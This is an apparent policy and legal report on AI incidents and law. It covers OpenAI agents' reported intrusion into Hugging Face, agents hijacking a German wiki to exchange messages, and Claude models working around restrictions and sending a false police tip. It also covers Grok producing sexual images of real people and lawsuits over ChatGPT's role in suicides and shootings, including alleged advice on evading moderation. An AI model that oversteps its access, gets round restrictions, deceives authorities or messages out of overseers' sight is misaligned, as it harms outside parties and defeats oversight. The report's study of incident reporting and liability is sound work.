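OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In the United States, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, KQED reported.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. Euractiv reports that OpenAI filed no formal report with the AI Office about agents that had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent researchers made the incident public. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit.

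Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another case, in which agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv wrote that it had not, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that the Commission had received a report but would not say when. If Euractiv is right about RubyGems, OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly and reporting only its gravest cases.

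OpenAI first described the Hugging Face intrusion as an "unprecedented cyber incident" and later as a case of misalignment. In July it promised to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework with its Safety Advisory Group and its board-level Safety and Security Committee. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a classification of the incident under that framework or its Frontier Governance Framework.

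Neither document makes such a classification easy, because both rate a model's capabilities rather than the severity of an event. The losses were also far below the Preparedness Framework's "severe harm". The intrusion could still be evidence for a higher capability rating, since it showed what the models could achieve against a real company. In September, OpenAI announced a separate internal framework for reporting misalignment faster.

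### The letter from 15 attorneys general

On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on behalf of a group of 15 state attorneys general. The letter warns of possible breaches of state and federal law, such as consumer protection and data privacy law, but cites no law written for AI developers. The signatories include Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania but none of the three states with frontier AI laws, so most of them had only general law to rely on.

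The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, including material on earlier intrusions and on employees' safety concerns, and to make sure no employee suffered for whistleblowing. They also asked it to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it conducts them responsibly.

The letter relies heavily on press reports and does not prove a violation. Consumer-protection law usually concerns what a company tells or sells to consumers, and Hugging Face was a bystander. A claim would be easier to make if OpenAI had misled customers about its safety practices, or if the agents had taken consumers' personal data. A criminal case would also be difficult, because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and nobody at OpenAI seems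 to have intended the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent.

Agreeing to the request to stop testing would also have a drawback. OpenAI relies partly on evaluations of this kind to decide whether a model needs stronger cybersecurity safeguards, so a long halt would leave it with less evidence about what its models can do. A short halt to secure the test environment is easier to defend. OpenAI did introduce stricter controls, which slowed its research.

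### Anthropic's disclosure in October

Anthropic had reported a similar case in the summer, when one of its models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Its October 9 disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described smaller acts by Claude models on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The models had not been intended to take these actions, and in most cases they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune described a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The false tip would be even harder to fit into SB 53 than the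 Hugging Face intrusion, because it injured nobody and deceived the police, not Anthropic. Yet the police had an obvious interest in hearing about it promptly, since they might have spent hours on a fabricated lead.

### Should more incidents be reportable?

Arnold and Llerena argue that the state laws require information too late. A government would learn little new from a report about 50 deaths, but a report about an unexpected attack with limited damage could help it prepare for a worse one. They also object that a developer must establish deception and increased risk before it has to report anything, even though officials need the report to find out whether either occurred. They would base the reporting requirement on what the government could learn from an event, for example about an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard.

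Their case is strongest for unreleased models, which are often more capable than anything on sale and which developers may run with fewer safeguards. Küsters compares AI testing with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

Voluntary disclosure has not been enough. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well the company had responded. A government investigator would not have to accept those terms. Voluntary disclosure also puts more open companies at a disadvantage. The attorneys general sent their letter less than two weeks after OpenAI's first statement, while a company that kept a similar incident quiet would have received no letter.

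One argument against wider reporting duties is that they would produce too many reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to capture every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A duty to report misbehavior in general would produce even more reports, because METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. Suppose a developer runs a million test sessions a month and an agent breaks a rule in one of every thousand. If the developer had to report each violation, it would file 12,000 reports a year, and a small state office could easily miss the one that mattered. OpenAI had a similar problem, since a warning sign that appears across millions of records is, according to Küsters, of little use as an alarm.

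Wider reporting duties could also discourage careful testing. If a company must report what its risk assessments uncover but can decide how thorough they are, it has a reason to look less closely. Detailed reports may also expose trade secrets or unfixed security flaws, and writing them takes staff away from containing the incident.

These arguments are mostly about how to design a reporting duty. Arnold and Llerena themselves propose periodic reports for most events, a brief first notice when a full one would interfere with the response, and permission to combine and anonymize cases. The Commission already tells companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The volume of reports is a good reason not to require a separate one for every rule an agent breaks, but a weak reason to exempt intrusions into other organizations' systems, which are much rarer and have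 an identifiable victim.

TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The amendment would cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face intrusion but not the false police tip, and probably not the German wiki.

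The proposal would also require developers to monitor unreleased models for such incidents. In this case, monitoring would have mattered more than any reporting deadline. OpenAI announced its role within a day of discovering it, but by then its agents had spent more than a week attacking its own systems and those of other companies.

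## Sexual images of real people made with Grok

Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real people without their consent, including images of children. Most safety frameworks cover cyberattacks such as the Hugging Face intrusion, but xAI's framework did not cover this kind of harm, no matter how many images users made. Several countries' laws already prohibited many of the images.

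### What happened, and how many images there were

On December 29, 2025, the social network X, which Musk also owns, gave its users a feature that used Grok to alter photographs of real people. Users could make a person appear undressed, in a bikini or in a sexual pose, The Independent reported. Grok posted the results on X. After a global outcry, X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical limits on undressing people on January 14.

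The standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed people in images after X made these changes, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images even when users wrote that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The most cited estimate of how many sexualized images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had produced over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65 percent, were sexualized, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample included 101 sexualized images of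 children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

The New York Times (2026) instead ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok had posted in the first week of January, one to find images of women and one to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Decoder puts the number of sexualized images of women at no less than 1.8 million in nine days. That is compatible with the nonprofit's total, which also includes men and children and covers two more days.

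The sample included only 101 images of children, so the true number of such images could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 through sampling error alone. It is even less certain how many of the 3 million images were illegal. The center did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, and a sexualized image of an adult is not necessarily illegal. But if even 1% of the images were illegal, Grok produced 30,000 illegal images in 11 days.

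### What xAI's framework covered

The malicious use section of xAI's August Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025) concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure, particularly those that could kill more than a hundred people or cost over $1 billion. The framework did not mention sexual images, so xAI did not track this kind of harm, and the injury to each victim was far smaller than anything xAI called catastrophic.

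The framework did contain a general rule that might have helped. xAI trained its models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit a crime with a risk of severe harm to others. A request for sexual images of a child fits that description, but xAI set no test or threshold for such requests, and the filters it described were for weapons and cyberterrorism. xAI also wrote that it monitored the public's exchanges with Grok on X, where the images appeared, and responded rapidly to the kinds of risk in the framework, which did not include such images.

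On December 30, the day after the photo feature appeared, xAI (2025) updated and renamed the document to comply with SB 53. The company replaced its own casualty figure with the state's definition of catastrophic risk and changed little else. SB 53 did not require the document to cover sexual images, which fall outside the law's list of conduct.

By June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) had rewritten the framework around the four mandatory risks in the EU Code of Practice. The new version says that severe harms may affect fundamental rights and that xAI may identify other risks, but it still does not mention sexual images. The Code includes such images only among its suggested risks.

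A developer can include this kind of harm in its framework, as Cohere did with child sexual exploitation. A capability threshold would still be a poor tool, because undressing someone in a photograph doesn't require an especially capable model, and safeguards and staff matter more. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

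### Platform law in the UK and the EU

The UK's Online Safety Act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material are among its priorities. These duties had applied to X since March 2025. Ofcom, the regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation a week later. It can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to block the site.

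Nine months later, Ofcom had still not issued a provisional finding. In an October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it narrowed the case to illegal content, after X had fixed a separate weakness that let some unverified accounts see pornography.

In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The act generally covers images from a chatbot only if users can share them with other users, if the chatbot searches the internet to produce them, or if they are pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore act if Grok made an illegal image on X, but had almost no power to act if the same model made the same image in the Grok app.

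UK criminal law also had a gap, because creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking for one, became unlawful only on February 6, after the worst of the surge. It was already a crime to possess an intimate image of a child or to share one of an adult without consent, even if AI had made the image.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26 and had not concluded it by early December. Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service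 or closely related to it, and that the Commission should not let platforms leave integrated services out of their assessments.

### State and federal law in the United States

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on January 14. Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing these images. He relied on laws that did not require him to show that the harm was catastrophic, including the state's laws on sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and unfair competition. He did not rely on SB 53 here or in his later case against OpenAI.

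The federal Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but Congress gave them a year to prepare. In January 2026, prosecutors could therefore charge someone who published such an image, but victims could not yet use the act to make X remove it. The Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce the removal requirement since May 19, 2026.

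The act covers publication, so it does not require a developer to build a model that refuses to make the images. It also defines an intimate image by nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes many of the bikini pictures.

### The EU ban on nudification

Since December 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make such images. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the two new entries in Article 5, the Act's list of banned practices. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material and makes no exception for consent.

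The ban binds providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, who use one. A provider may not sell a system whose purpose is to make this material. It also may not sell a general system without reasonable safety measures if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it. This second rule matters more for Grok. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the forbidden purpose, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A newspaper that illustrates its articles with an image generator is not liable merely because someone else could misuse the same tool.

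The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for breaches of the rules on systemic risk.

Legislators quickly added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, did not include the ban and aimed mainly to simplify and delay some duties. After the Grok images appeared, Spain proposed a new prohibition to the other member states. Some were cautious in their comments, which the Council of the EU (2026) collected. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the package, and Germany was still examining the text. The Council and the European Parliament took up the idea in March and agreed on the ban in May. The amendments entered into force on July 27, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

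The digital rights network EDRi accepts that the harms are real, but its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that legislators rushed the ban and should have used the Act's existing procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. The analysis also objects that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits.

### A rule without a threshold of scale

The EU ban prohibits a specific output, so unlike a safety framework, it does not depend on the number of victims, the financial damage or the computing power used to train the model. A small company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs would break the ban even if its only customer used the app on one colleague without that colleague's consent.

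For a general system such as Grok, the ban is less absolute. A single result that nobody can reproduce would probably not put xAI in breach, because the ban depends on what was foreseeable and whether the safeguards were adequate. There will be disputes over what counts as foreseeable and adequate. For example, a company could point to filters that stop 99 percent of attempts, but a million attempts would still produce 10,000 images. The Commission's draft guidelines may settle some of this, but its consultation on them runs until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The ban therefore took effect before providers had final guidance.

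Bans like this suit outputs that legislators can define precisely and that have almost no legitimate use. Sexual images of real people who have not consented meet both conditions fairly well. Political persuasion is hard to define precisely and has many legitimate uses, which is one reason the Code of Practice calls for developers to assess manipulation instead of banning persuasive models.

### Slow enforcement and divided responsibility

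The photo feature was open to all users for 11 days, and the regulators' cases have taken most of a year. X restricted the feature before any regulator had reached a decision, so public pressure and the threat of enforcement did more than any penalty. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new prohibitions when it has not vigorously enforced its existing rules. Her objection is strong for X, which the Digital Services Act already covered, but weaker for standalone apps, whose providers don't run a social network and may have no duties under platform law. The ban fills that gap, but it will do little for victims if each case takes as long as these have.

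X first blamed its users. In early January, its safety account warned that "Anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The people who typed the requests bear much of the blame, but xAI could have made Grok refuse. Makers of ordinary photo-editing software do not usually answer for what their customers do with it, but Grok edited the images itself and posted the results. Changing one model is also far easier than prosecuting thousands of users in dozens of countries.

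The EU ban places the duty to build in safeguards on the provider. It does less about individuals, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. If a teenager at home uses AI to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude image, any case against the teenager would normally depend on national criminal law. Victims may also sue the developer under general law.

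The ban's precision is also a weakness, because it leaves out harms its drafters did not name. Cuatrecasas notes that altering an image does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of a sexual act. The ban may therefore allow Grok to put a woman in a bikini, however humiliating she finds the picture. Vergnolle reports that some of the images showed children suffering physical harm. The ban would probably also not cover a realistic picture of a real child who is injured but fully clothed and not in a sexual situation.

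Broader laws can cover some of these cases. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on February 3. It is examining whether they processed personal data lawfully and whether they built adequate safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Neither question depends on whether an image is sexual. Unlike Ofcom's investigation, this one also includes the development of Grok.

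## ChatGPT, suicide and violence in the courts

Families, survivors and governments have sued OpenAI over suicides and killings by people who used ChatGPT. Under general law, one wrongful death is enough for a lawsuit. Each of these cases involves one death or a few, far below the threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which does not track self-harm or shootings.

Most of the public evidence comes from the people suing OpenAI or from the company's replies. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found OpenAI liable for a death, and the known rulings mostly concern procedure.

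### The main lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death, wrote a suicide note for him, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), which draws on the Raines' filing, quotes ChatGPT telling him it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings".

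OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the death. According to the company, Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years, and ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had broken its terms of use by getting around safeguards and by using the service as a minor without a parent's consent. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still give dangerous answers at other times.

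On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought four claims under the state's consumer protection law and six others: negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. He is also suing Sam Altman personally. A federal judge has since returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In late September, Uthmeier asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

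Florida's case also covers violence against other people. In April 2025, a student at Florida State University shot and killed two people and injured six. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT told the student when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the attack, how his handgun worked. State prosecutors opened a separate criminal investigation after reading the chat logs, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

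OpenAI faces three further suits over that shooting in federal court. It argues that it could not have known what the student planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also invoked the First Amendment. The widow of one victim replies that free speech does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

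On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands would restrict self-improving models until OpenAI shows the models are aligned with human values. A judge may struggle to connect that remedy to the injuries of teenagers who used a chatbot.

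OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. An average reveals little about the heaviest users, who are the most likely to appear in these lawsuits.

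Private plaintiffs have also filed dozens of suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, announced three more on October 16, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Negligence and a company's own standards

A plaintiff in a negligence case must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. The defendant often points out that it did what everyone else in its industry did.

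The classic American answer to that defense is *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals case from 1932. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. With working radios, they would have received weather warnings in time to take shelter, but most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible anyway. He reasoned that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting available devices, so courts must decide what care requires.

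OpenAI's claim to be ahead of the industry is therefore relevant evidence, but a jury could accept it and still find that the whole industry was careless. The timing of OpenAI's safeguards also matters, because it introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam Raine's death, and its product for teenagers in August 2026.

In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), California's Supreme Court also allowed a jury to consider an employer's own safety rules as evidence of what due care required. But such rules do not set the legal standard by themselves. A company is not negligent merely because it took ordinary care when its rules required more, and following lax rules does not by itself protect it from liability.

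The Raines have used OpenAI's rules in this way. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its instructions on suicide before Adam died. OpenAI had earlier instructed ChatGPT to refuse such conversations, but its May 2024 instructions were to stay in the conversation and offer support. If that is right, the old rule suggests that OpenAI knew of a safer response. OpenAI can answer that cutting off a person in distress may also be dangerous, so changing the rule was not necessarily careless.

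Uthmeier uses the Preparedness Framework in a similar way. He alleges that OpenAI squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to launch the model a day before a Google product, and that employees were dismayed to see the framework treated as an afterthought. These allegations may help show a careless attitude, but they are weak evidence about the cause of a suicide. Even months of the framework's tests would probably not have shown OpenAI how GPT-4o responds to a suicidal teenager over hundreds of conversations.

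The GPT-4o system card of August 2024 is better evidence of what OpenAI could foresee, because it discussed the risk that users would become emotionally reliant on the model. Uthmeier also quotes OpenAI's admission on April 29, 2025 that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission concerned an update that OpenAI had released a few days earlier and then withdrew. Adam Raine died on April 11 and the Florida State shooting took place on April 17, so neither can have involved that update.

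American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, because that would give companies a reason not to improve. Courts may admit such evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a safeguard was feasible if the defendant denies it. California's state courts make an exception for strict product liability, so the Raines may be able to use OpenAI's later parental controls for that part of their case.

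Causation may be the hardest element to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death, although there are exceptions. A deliberate crime by someone else raises a similar difficulty. Plaintiffs will argue that the suicide or crime was exactly the danger that made OpenAI's conduct careless, and that a foreseeable act should not excuse the company.

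### When a company undertakes to protect people

American law does not ordinarily require a stranger to rescue anyone, but a person who begins to protect someone may have to do so with reasonable care. As the rule is usually stated, a careless rescuer is liable if the effort increased the danger, if the rescuer took over a duty that somebody else owed to the victim, or if the victim or others relied on the effort.

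OpenAI scans conversations for signs of danger, has staff review some of them, and closes accounts. This looks like an effort to protect the public, but the conditions for liability on that basis are hard to meet when a user later attacks a stranger, because closing an account seldom makes the attacker more dangerous and a victim who has never heard of the monitoring cannot have relied on it.

The doctrine fits some users' cases better. Uthmeier describes the case of Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025. ChatGPT allegedly told him it would alert the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans, but did not do so. OpenAI's published policy in August 2025 was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If the allegation is true, ChatGPT promised a protection that OpenAI did not provide. His family would still have to show that someone relied on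 the promise, for instance that he expected help to come and so did not look for it elsewhere.

Uthmeier's own negligence claim makes the much broader allegation that OpenAI voluntarily assumed its duties "as a condition for the privilege" of selling ChatGPT in Florida. On that view, every seller would have undertaken to protect the public, and the doctrine would add nothing to the ordinary duty of care.

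### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Florida's complaint relies on two common tests for a defective design. A design is defective under the first if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under the second if the product's dangers outweighed its benefits, especially if a safer design was available.

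None of this applies unless ChatGPT is a product. In a motion described in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product and argues that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use the factual information it provides.

Courts have long been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom collectors became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because it concerned the book's ideas. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

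The best-known ruling on chatbots came in May 2025, in a case against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. Judge Anne Conway allowed product liability claims to continue if they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas or expressions in its output. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision, and other judges are free to disagree.

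Her distinction would help some plaintiffs against OpenAI much more than others. The Raines and Florida complain of design features such as missing age checks, a memory that is on by default, and a tendency to prolong conversations. Instructions for operating a handgun look more like the contents of a book, so the families of the Florida State victims would do better to argue that ChatGPT was defective because it failed to connect a series of alarming questions from the same user.

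### Claims about safety

Consumer protection law lets a state avoid some of these difficulties. Florida must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment, but it need not prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Each willful violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. In its separate fraud claim, Florida alleges that consumers actually relied on what OpenAI told them.

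OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission is vague, and a court might dismiss it as ordinary advertising. "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is more specific, so a court can compare it with what the default settings did. OpenAI could argue that "helps" promises only some protection, and it can point to existing safeguards.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed to test its models adequately. This allegation could make a safety framework relevant even to harms the framework does not track. A parent who reads that a company evaluates every model before release may assume the evaluation covered risks to children. If it did not, the company may have to correct that impression. SB 53's narrower ban on misleading statements might not cover such a case.

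### Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's rule for calling the police

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Another 27 people were injured, The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reported.

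OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, after she described scenes of gun violence. Employees discussed calling the police, but the company decided against it. After the attack, OpenAI said it referred users to law enforcement only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had not found credible or imminent planning in her conversations.

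The decision may have been correct under that rule, because an attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense. The weakness was in the rule, since OpenAI could apply it correctly and still miss a person who was becoming more dangerous over time.

OpenAI also failed to keep her off the service. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that she opened a second account. This failure may matter more in court than the June decision because it concerns help she could have received closer to the attack.

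In late February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened the rule so that a case could qualify for referral even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. The company said it would have referred the banned account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Because the suits are in federal court, the victims generally cannot use this change to prove that the old rule was negligent.

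Evan Solomon, Canada's federal minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on September 21, seeking money for a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province contends that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised, despite Altman's public apologies. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

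The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If true, the recommendation would be strong evidence that a reasonable company could have seen the danger, though a company is not negligent merely because its employees disagreed.

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that the province also claims "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack. Nobody has established that. Police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. A call from OpenAI might have led them to look again with better information, or they might have recorded it and done nothing more.

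The victims and their families had filed 37 claims of their own when Global News published *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. In September, the company asked the court to dismiss dozens of these suits, arguing that British Columbia's courts were better placed to judge the province's law and institutions. Three days later, the province sued in California.

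OpenAI also disputes the plaintiffs' account of what ChatGPT did. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company accuses them of quoting selectively and says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures could help OpenAI by suggesting that its safeguards often worked. But they also mean that one person made more than 1,800 requests alarming or improper enough for ChatGPT to refuse, which could help the plaintiffs argue that someone at the company should have noticed.

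ChatGPT may not have refused all of her requests. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making a 3D-printed gun. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered OpenAI to unseal the conversations but allowed it to redact tactical advice and guidance on making weapons (Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). These redactions suggest that the logs contain such material, but they do not show whether ChatGPT's help affected the attack.

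### The duty to warn

OpenAI's main legal argument is that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. That duty comes from the California Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A patient at a university clinic had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later the patient killed her.

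The court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court wrote that confidentiality matters, but that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

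California has since narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a juvenile who had said he would kill a child in his neighborhood but had not named one. He killed a neighborhood child within a day of his release. The California Supreme Court found that the county had no duty to warn because there was no identifiable victim. A later statute limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person.

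This is a serious obstacle for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs. Even if a court treated OpenAI like a therapist, the plaintiffs would need to show that Van Rootselaar had threatened someone identifiable. Scenes of gun violence without a named target probably would not be enough, though a threat against her former school might be.

British Columbian law might not help them either. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case from that province, Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to break legal confidentiality over a man's plan to kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver. The court required a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group, a test close to OpenAI's old rule. It did not settle whether a professional must disclose such a danger.

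One argument for extending the duty is that OpenAI's reviewers had read the conversations and considered them dangerous enough for a ban. The company was probably the only organization with that information, and a report to the police would have taken minutes. Another argument is that many people confide in ChatGPT as they would in a counselor, and OpenAI benefits from that trust.

The comparison with therapy is imperfect, however, because a therapist examines a patient in person over time and is trained to judge what the patient means, while OpenAI's staff see text from someone who may be writing a novel, testing the system or joking. The plaintiffs therefore have a better argument if ChatGPT gave practical help, because OpenAI would then have contributed to the danger, and the rule that protects bystanders would matter less.

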